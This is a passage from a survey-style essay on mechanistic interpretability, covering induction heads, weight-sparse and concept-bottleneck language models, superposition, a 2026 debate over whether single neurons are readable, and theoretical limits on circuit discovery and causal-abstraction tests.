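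*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by an overlapping team, makes the same case at a more abstract level, much as programmers regard breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of connections, as one algorithm however its data is stored. Each frequency rules out some candidate answers, and a few frequencies together leave only one. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and experiments with moduli of very different sizes agreed. A designer can use this prediction without inspecting the network's internals.

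Still, Zhong and colleagues' measurements differed widely between their two networks, and networks with similar first stages can still differ. The new networks were also trained with different settings from the old ones, and the theory assumes that each unit follows a single frequency, so it is unclear how well it covers the networks without circles. Whether there is one procedure or two seems to depend mostly on how detailed the description is. The two XOR networks in the first section raise the same problem, since both combine two hidden units at the output, but the units detect different things. A coarse description is easier to predict from the architecture, but it may leave out what a designer wants to know, such as which sums a network is most likely to get wrong.

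### What recurs in separately trained models

Induction heads are the best-known example of a mechanism that recurs in language models. Heads are the parts of an attention layer that run in parallel. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later contains "Ms" again. An induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Ms" and makes that word, "Okafor", more likely to come next. This usually takes two layers. A head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and a head in the second searches for a mark that matches the current token.

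*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported induction heads in many transformers and linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts. It measured this ability as the model's loss on the 500th token minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain how induction heads form in a modified transformer trained on a very simple task. They proved that training moves the weights in only 19 dimensions, however many weights there are, and observed that three of these account for the head's appearance. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the context length. Designers can therefore predict what will form in this model and roughly when.

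Ordinary language models are less predictable. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined versions of Pythia-14M, a small language model, that had the same architecture, were trained on the same text in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. Their ability to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words developed in much the same way, but the attention heads most important for it were in different layers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four models with different starting points and found that their large-scale structures strongly resembled each other, with some differences that it did not investigate.

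It is harder to tell whether separately trained models share individual features, because researchers usually find features with sparse autoencoders, which also start from random weights. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measured how many features recur when only the autoencoder's starting weights change. With 512 features, 91.8% had a match in the second version, compared with 87.0% for 4,096 features and 54.5% for 32,768. If two large autoencoders trained on the same model differ this much, a mismatch between the features found in two models is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

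*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, criticises treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. Models may use some of the same circuits for several programming languages. The study found that the ranking of how much the languages share was consistent across models, but the amount of sharing varied.

On this evidence, a designer can reasonably expect a new transformer to contain induction heads, but can't say which layer will contain the heads for a given ability without inspecting the model. Researchers know what to expect largely because they have already studied the insides of other trained models, so if computations recur, designers have fewer weights to read but still depend on someone having read some first.

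### Building networks to be legible

Designers could also choose an architecture that makes the learned computation easier to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that they should use models that are interpretable from the outset rather than explain black boxes afterwards, which she says is likely to perpetuate bad practice in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, which it says most people in machine learning do not try to do. It also expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

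The usual objection is about scale. A model that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend may need only a few quantities that already have names, such as age and number of previous convictions. Nobody has named all the quantities a language model uses to write an essay or a program. Constraints that have no drawbacks in a small model might also have serious ones in a large model.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried one such constraint at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had very few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

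For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models with the same overall performance. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which shows that the model was using it.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (units and the points where they read and write information) and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. These components have 41 connections in all, so even the ones the circuit doesn't use are few enough to check.

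Another circuit determines whether a list in the code is nested inside another list, in which case it must end with two brackets. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages them over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from their description of the circuit, then confirmed it on long lists they had not used to find the circuit. Similarly capable dense models make the same mistake.

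Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, a larger model was both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers have not been able to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Their three detailed examples were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

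Weight-sparse models could still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, which was not true of dense models.

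### Language models with named concepts

Another approach leaves most of the network unchanged and adds a layer of concepts that people have named. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues more generally that designers should build concepts into language models instead of searching for them after training. The largest example so far is Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, then trained the model to express its activations in terms of these concepts just before it produces an output.

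The score for each possible token is then an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. For instance, "aspirin" might get 2.0 from a concept for medicines, 0.7 from one for pain and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total of 3.0. A user who suppresses the concept for medicines removes its 2.0 directly, with no further training.

The report by Madsen and colleagues also addresses the objection about scale. They compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that those with the layer did slightly worse, by a margin that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer contains 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, but the overhead is larger in small models. In *The Standard Interpretable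 Model* (2026), a network of this type with 623 concepts has 6.07 million weights, 44% more than the plain version.

These performance figures come from the company that built the model, and eight billion weights is far fewer than the largest models have. A more basic limitation is that the sum is exact only for the last step, from concepts to output. It does not show how the many earlier layers, which are an ordinary transformer, activate the concept for medicines.

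A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the further doubt that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the final scores, because the scores are sums of their contributions. But a concept labelled "medicines" might also carry other information that helps the model predict the next word, which would make its label misleading.

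The designers also did not choose everything the model represents. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs reports thousands of concepts that it had never explicitly trained the model to learn, including British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. The researchers had to discover these after training, as they would in any other network. Steerling-8B makes such concepts easier to find, with much smaller drawbacks than weight sparsity, but it makes only the last step of the computation interpretable, whereas Gao and colleagues could trace a small circuit from input to output.

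## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

Gao and colleagues, like Guide Labs, had to build new kinds of network to get parts that people can read. Designers of an ordinary network wouldn't need to do this if its units, usually called neurons, already had clear meanings. They could record which neurons were active on an input, look up what each one stood for and follow the computation. If neurons don't have clear meanings, designers need substitutes, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and have to check that these describe the original network correctly.

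For several years, much of the field accepted that most neurons in language models were unreadable, and superposition was the leading explanation. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, argued that it was mistaken.

### How features can share neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so a designer who sees only that it is active can't tell which of the two is in the picture.

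According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons arise because a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it gives the features overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one feature has the direction (1, 0) while another has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activations are 1 and 0. Later layers can estimate a feature's strength by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. For the first feature this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is correct. For the second it gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, although that feature is absent.

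This false reading is called interference. The first neuron in the example is polysemantic, because its activation is 1 for one feature and 0.6 for the other. Perpendicular directions would not interfere, but two neurons allow only two of them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built very small networks to see when training produces this arrangement. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then rebuild it:

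h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and multiplying by Wᵀ gives the readings described above. Training minimises the squared error in the rebuilt list, weighting each feature by its importance.

Without the ReLU, the network kept the m most important features and dropped the others, however sparse the features were. The version with a ReLU did the same when the features were always present. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than m of them, starting with the less important ones.

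When five equally important features had to fit into two dimensions and each was present 5% of the time, the network arranged them as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart. If all the directions have length 1, the readings before the bias and the ReLU are as follows:

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
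| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only A is present, the ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. The bias also lowers A's reading to 0.69, which the network can correct by making the directions longer. When A and C are both present, B has the highest reading even though it is absent.

Such errors do little harm overall because they are rare. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the five occur together on only 2.3% of inputs. If each were present half the time, this would happen on 81% of inputs, and sharing would work poorly.

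The switch from one strategy to the other can be abrupt. Consider two features and a single dimension. The network can store only one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that a positive activation stands for the first and a negative one for the second. Let p be the probability that each feature is present, and let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I. Without biases, the average errors are

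drop the second feature: I p / 3

store both: (1 + I) p² / 6

Dropping the second feature causes an error every time that feature occurs, while storing both causes an error only when they occur together, which is why p is squared in that case. If the second feature is half as important as the first and p is 0.8, the loss is 0.133 from dropping it and 0.16 from storing both. If p is 0.1, the losses are 0.017 and 0.0025. The better strategy changes at p = 2/3, where the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found it both in calculations like this one and in trained networks. In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, opposite pairs worked so well that the networks used them over a wide range of sparsities.

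These experiments prove that training can produce superposition. They are much weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers invented the features and, in the basic version, made them independent. Features of real text are often related, as "cat" and "fur" are, and putting related features together might benefit a network. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what generalises to real networks.

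Applying a function such as ReLU to each neuron's activation gives features a reason to line up with single neurons, but does not force them to. Some lists of activations have no such function applied to each entry. A designer could rotate one of these lists, adjust the weights that read it, and get exactly the same outputs, so there is no reason for a single entry to mean anything. With ReLU, the same rotation would change what the network computes, because ReLU acts on each entry separately.

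A more basic doubt is whether a network's computation consists of separate features at all. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises this doubt and distinguishes several versions of the idea that networks represent the variables they compute with as directions. The post was written by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who later remarked that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". If a network's computation does not consist of separate features, searching for the meaning of each neuron or each direction might miss part of what the network does.

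### The attempt to label GPT-2 XL

Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

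By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. About 1,700, or 0.6%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer. The project also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, and these averaged 0.718 in the same layer. One would expect this if the network stored its features in combinations of neurons.

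A low score can also mean that the explainer was not good enough. When OpenAI announced the project, it acknowledged that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans did. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when more capable models did the explaining. This suggests that some of the neurons had meanings GPT-4 missed. But scores fell sharply when the researchers tried to explain larger models, which are the ones designers most need to understand.

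Even the high-scoring explanations were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8 and treated each as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. They tested each neuron on sentences containing words that fit its explanation, and on average it responded to 64% of the items the explanation covered. They also examined text that had activated the neuron, and on average the explanation covered only half of the items the neuron responded to. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

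The explanations did carry some information, since they got a combined score of 0.56 when paired with their own neurons and 0 when paired with neurons at random. But Huang and colleagues found little or no evidence that the model used the neurons in the way the explanations implied. In one type of test, the model completes a sentence such as "The year after 2000 is". If a neuron stands for the year, copying its activation from a prompt about a different year should change the answer. A designer could not use a label that fails this test to control the model, but the label may still be correct, because the model may spread the year over many neurons, so that changing one has no visible effect.

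### Cammarata's case that neurons are readable

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He says in it that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. The blogger thezvi reproduces long extracts from the essay in *I Can See Everything*.

Cammarata begins with the cat-and-car neuron, which he and his colleagues presented in 2020 as a textbook case of unrelated concepts in one unit. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate it, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that foxes' faces activate the neuron, while a dobermann's muzzle and a snail's shell do not.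 Cammarata had studied the network, InceptionV1, for thousands of hours, but says he saw the pattern within about five seconds once he asked what the pictures had in common. He reports more than a hundred other neurons in the network that detect a pose shared by different kinds of object.

He calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and develops related ones, which then lead to others. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic, but "diy" connects them.

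Superposition and recursive generalization give nearly opposite reasons why two things share a neuron. Under superposition, they share it because they are unrelated and seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. Under recursive generalization, they share it because they are similar for the network's task. Cammarata, who helped propose both explanations, now thinks the second was basically right. He attributes most of the remaining difficulty to poor tools, poor explanations and networks that learned badly.

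His most persuasive example is a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. He thought he had at last found an arbitrary mixture. But the strings were in Base64, a code for writing data as ordinary letters and digits, and when he decoded them they contained "pr" words. The Bengali also fitted the pattern once it was translated. A person who could read neither Base64 nor Bengali could not have seen this from the original list.

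Using modern AI tools, Cammarata found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. He used the same model as the 2023 project, so the increase from 1.7% cannot be due to newer models having more readable neurons.

Cammarata counts neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model from Alibaba. Many language models use neurons whose activation can be negative as well as positive, unlike a ReLU's, and the two ends of this range are the neuron's poles. For example, a neuron that reached +4 on text about rain and −3 on text about contracts would have two poles with one job each. In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining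 2 to 4%. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

If the figures hold up, larger networks may be easier to read in one respect. A network with more neurons can give each a narrower job, and Cammarata thinks narrow jobs are easier to recognise. His examples include a neuron for the righteousness someone feels when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Each neuron he understands also limits what its neighbours could be doing. In 2023, by contrast, scores fell for larger models. He could reply that GPT-4 was unlikely at the time to recognise anything as specific as righteousness about a bargain, but testing this would require running the old scoring on the new explanations.

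Independent evidence supports the idea that neurons are usable units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, so describing a computation in terms of neurons takes no more active parts than describing it in terms of autoencoder features. They then used neurons to trace circuits. The finding removes one reason for training an auxiliary network, but a description with few parts may still include parts that a person can't name.

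### What counts as one meaning

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of language models preliminary. The essay has not been peer reviewed. A technical companion paper was still to come when the news reports appeared, and there was no sign of it by early November 2026.

Much of the excitement about the essay came from comparing 1.7% with 90%, which thezvi points out is not a like-for-like comparison.

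| | 2023 project | 2026 sample | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Standard | GPT-4's explanation predicts the activations well | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures are the fairest to compare, but even they use different standards. Counting by poles also makes a network look more readable than counting by neurons. The neuron for rain and contracts would count as two successes in the audit, whereas in 2023 a single explanation would have had to cover both. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in about 81% of neurons, and even in those neurons the two jobs may be unrelated.

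Nanda thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A designer who knew the "iy" neuron only by its label would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself", even if Cammarata is right about how its meanings came together. To predict the neuron's behavior, the designer needs the list of offshoots as well as the main meaning. A revision of the essay on 30 October similarly clarified that the cat-and-car neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share.

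People are also good at finding a common thread in a list after they have seen it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships, insulin and several other things, then reveals that all of them come from Italy. The example is meant to show that a seemingly random list can make sense, but it also shows how easily an ingenious reader could invent a meaning for a neuron that has none. The label "things from Italy" is credible only if the neuron also responds to Italian shoes and does not respond to a Japanese sports car. The V shape does rather well by this standard, since it accounts for the dobermann and the snail's shell as well as the cats and cars. It is not known whether most of the labels in the audit would do as well.

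Weak activations can also hide a second meaning. In the example with two neurons, the first neuron reached 1 for its own feature and 0.6 for the other. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated it most strongly would find one clear meaning and miss that the network also used the neuron for the other feature. thezvi's summary of the essay allows for some use of low-level activations, so a neuron that mainly represents one feature could still take part in superposition.

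Nanda argues that a full understanding of a network requires knowing how its neurons connect to form circuits, as well as what each one means, Head Topics reports. Someone who knew only what each hidden unit of the XOR network detects could not tell whether the output adds the two activations, which gives XOR, or subtracts one from the other, which gives a different function. That network has only nine numbers, so a designer can check by reading the weights. This is harder in a language model, where many neurons can affect each output and attention changes which tokens they receive information from.

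In Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that nobody could guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might combine with one for socks as part of a plan to take over the world. The example is fanciful, but it illustrates how neurons with harmless labels could together perform a harmful computation. The 2 to 4% of poles that Cammarata does not understand also leave the picture incomplete. In a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

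Cammarata partly answers this by describing neurons as control flow, the part of a program that decides which instructions run next, rather than simply as nouns. He says that a neuron often serves to let some information through to a region of the network and keep other information out. On this view, explaining a neuron already includes explaining some of its connections. The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced suggest that researchers can move from neurons to circuits while keeping the neuron as their unit of analysis, but that doesn't make the circuits short enough to grasp.

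Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells an interpretability product called Ember, according to Contrary Research, and investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. However, Cammarata is rejecting a view he helped spread, which is hard to do publicly. Reactions to the essay were too divided to be much help in judging it. Some OpenAI employees called it historic, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, a co-author of the 2023 project, were reportedly far less impressed.

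### A blind test

The disagreement about what counts as one meaning would matter less if the labels had to make predictions. Huang and colleagues provide most of the method. A blind test of Cammarata's claim could go as follows:

1. An independent group draws several hundred neurons at random from GPT-2 XL and from a recent model, and fixes the list before anyone has looked at them.
2. Analysts see one set of texts with each neuron's activations, write down its meaning, including any offshoots, and cannot change it afterwards.
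3. Other people, who have never seen the activations, use the written meanings to predict how the neurons will respond to new texts. Some of the texts fit the description, some narrowly miss it, and some come from the whole range of the neuron's activations, including the weak ones.
4. The group changes the neurons' activations in the running model and checks whether the outputs change as the descriptions imply.

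The test also needs neurons that are known to be polysemantic. The group could make these by adding the activations of two unrelated neurons and presenting the sum to the analysts as if it were one neuron. If the analysts found one main job for 90% of the real neurons but only 10% of the mixtures, their judgement would be quite reliable. If they found one for 80% of the mixtures as well, the 90% figure would mostly reflect their ability to think of common threads.

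The descriptions would also need a length limit, because a long enough list of offshoots can fit any neuron. Applying the same procedure to features from a sparse autoencoder would show whether designers lose anything by reading the neurons directly.

Recursive generalization is a claim about how neurons develop, so it needs a different test. Engineers often save copies of a network during training. If Cammarata is right about the "iy" neuron, it should respond only to "iy" in the earlier copies, then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". Superposition gives no reason to expect each new meaning to be related to the one before it.

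## Whether there are limits in principle to understanding a trained network

A blind test of how well researchers understand particular neurons today would not show whether anyone could ever understand a whole network, since future tools may succeed where current ones fail. Some theorists have therefore looked for barriers that no tool could remove. They argue that circuits are too hard to find, that many explanations fit the same network, that the standard test of an explanation is too easy to pass, or that training produces computations with no shorter description.

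### The cost of finding a small circuit

Researchers who look for a circuit usually want a small one, because a circuit that contains most of the network explains very little. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation such searches need in plain layered networks, which also form part of every transformer. They call one of their problems Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit:

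Given: a network M, an input x and a number u.

Find: a circuit C in M with at most u units such that C(x) = M(x), if there is one.

A local circuit has to match the network on only one input, while a global circuit has to match it on all inputs. In the XOR network, the hidden unit h1 is enough for the input 1, 0, because it produces the right output when h2 is held at 0. No single hidden unit is enough for the global version. For example, h1 alone gives the wrong answer for 0, 1.

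The obvious method is to try every subset of the components, which is feasible only when there are few of them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small. But 300 components have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Even a method that avoids trying every circuit is unlikely to always be quick, because Adolfi and colleagues proved that the local problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it once, but a method that always found one quickly would also give quick solutions to thousands of other problems. Computer scientists have looked for such solutions for decades, and most believe that none exist. The global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still, because there is no obvious quick way even to check a proposed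 circuit. If the network has 100 yes-or-no inputs, the circuit might differ from it on any of about 10³⁰ combinations of those inputs. Many of these circuit problems remain hard when the network is shallow or when an approximate answer would do.

These theorems are about the worst case. If the usual conjectures are true, every fast method fails on some networks, but training may never produce those networks. Such proofs translate a known hard puzzle into a network's weights. Training is also hard in the worst case. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that finding weights to fit a set of examples is NP-complete even for a network of three units. Engineers train networks with billions of weights anyway, because the examples they care about are not the ones in the proof. Finding circuits may also be feasible in practice, though nobody has shown that it is. Adolfi and colleagues discuss whether trained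 networks avoid the worst case.

Researchers can also look for a circuit that isn't necessarily the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues proved that a fast method exists for finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one unit whose removal would make the output wrong. If we remove a network's units one by one, the output starts out right and ends up wrong (assuming the empty network gives a wrong output), so at least one removal must change it from right to wrong. Testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the remaining range finds such a removal among a million units in about 20 runs. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, but it may still include many units it doesn't need.

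Not all reverse engineering depends on searching through subsets. Nanda and colleagues explained the adding network by recognising trigonometry in its weights. Even in the worst case, the theorems limit only the speed of a search, which would still finish given unlimited time, so they do not make a network inaccessible in the strongest sense. They do give designers a reason to doubt any tool said to find the smallest circuit in every network. Work such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

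### Several explanations for one network

A search can also return too many answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. There are four possible circuits, and any unit outside the circuit stays at 0.

| Circuit | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
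|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network (A and B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four circuits reproduce the network's normal outputs. Two of these tie for smallest, and there is no reason to choose A over B. The last two columns show that only the circuit with both units responds to forced values as the network does, which rules out the others.

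Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem in trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used toy tasks and networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, according to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). They searched for interpretations of circuits and for parts of the network that matched particular algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises the result as overwhelming non-identifiability. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

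The XOR network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its hidden units are never both 1, so "the output is 1 if either hidden unit is 1" and "the output is 1 if exactly one hidden unit is 1" are equally accurate for every input. If someone forces both units to 1, the output is 2, which fits neither interpretation.

A mathematical argument gives reason to expect the same in large models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same task, and it traces this to superposition. Part of the argument is counting. Suppose 40 connections each add between 0 and 1 to an answer's score. They have about 1.1 trillion subsets, but every subset's total lies between 0 and 40. If we divide that range into steps of a millionth, each step contains an average of 27,000 subsets. Subsets with almost the same total lead to the same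 answer unless the decision is extremely close. Such a match may be an arithmetical coincidence, so the proof is better evidence against using faithfulness as the only test of a circuit than for the idea that a network has thousands of mechanisms.

Studies of pre-trained models disagree about how different the alternative circuits are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights that differed in structure but carried out identical functions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* used natural-language questions to test every subset of the neurons that an ordinary analysis would report. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

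Some of the variety comes from the researchers' choices. In the same study, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with values from other inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which aims to guarantee stable results, notes that using different examples of the same concept can yield a substantially different circuit.

The fact that several explanations fit a network equally well does not make the network inaccessible to its designers. In the case of A and B, the network has two pathways, either of which is sufficient, and the right explanation mentions both. Other explanations make different predictions about an experiment nobody has done yet, and researchers can do that experiment. If no possible experiment separates two explanations, they may be the same explanation in different words, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue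 about the Clock and the Pizza.

An engineer may not need a unique explanation if the one in use predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Uniqueness matters more when someone uses an explanation as evidence. If a company submits a circuit to show how its model makes decisions, and an equally competent analyst could have submitted another that works differently, the circuit is poor evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* measures this weakness and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to reasonable changes in the analysis.

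An exhaustive search can still give a definite result. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether they had received an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were right every time, so a designer could not have told them apart by their test results. The search found differences inside them. By a strict criterion, the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

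### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

Some of the algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found had passed a test based on causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use an example with two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this task first works out whether the left pair matches, stores the result, and then compares it with the right pair. A researcher can test whether a network does the same:

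1. Choose a base input, such as A A B C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no".
2. Choose a source input, such as D E F F, in which the left pair doesn't match.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but replace its stored result with the one from the source. Now neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm answers "yes".
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations that supposedly store the result with those from the source. If the network also answers "yes", it has behaved like the algorithm.

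The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. If the accuracy is 100%, the researcher says the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of this type.

The stored result may be spread over many units, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new variables. They swap the value of one variable, then convert the variables back into activations. They usually train the map to make these swaps succeed and restrict it to rotations or similar linear functions.

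Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task passes the test in every network that solves it, which makes the test worthless. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the activations always identify the input. An unrestricted map can therefore work like a codebook with an entry for each input. The entry for A A B C would contain "left pair matches", even if the network never compares the left pair. Another assumption is that for every output, some activations produce it. After a swap, the codebook can convert the new variables into whichever activations lead to the algorithm's answer, so the swap succeeds even if only the codebook contains the algorithm.

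Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. With the most complex maps, a small network with random weights reached more than 80% accuracy on the pairs task. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ana and Ben met at the station, and Ben handed a book to", where the right continuation is "Ana". Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned to do this. Yet a complex map aligned the researchers' algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

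Restricting the maps to linear functions removes this problem, because a linear map cannot store an arbitrary codebook. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability. In the network for the pairs task, linear maps became less accurate at the third layer, while complex maps stayed near-perfect at every layer. Testing on new material is another safeguard. A complex map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names failed when they tested it with another set.

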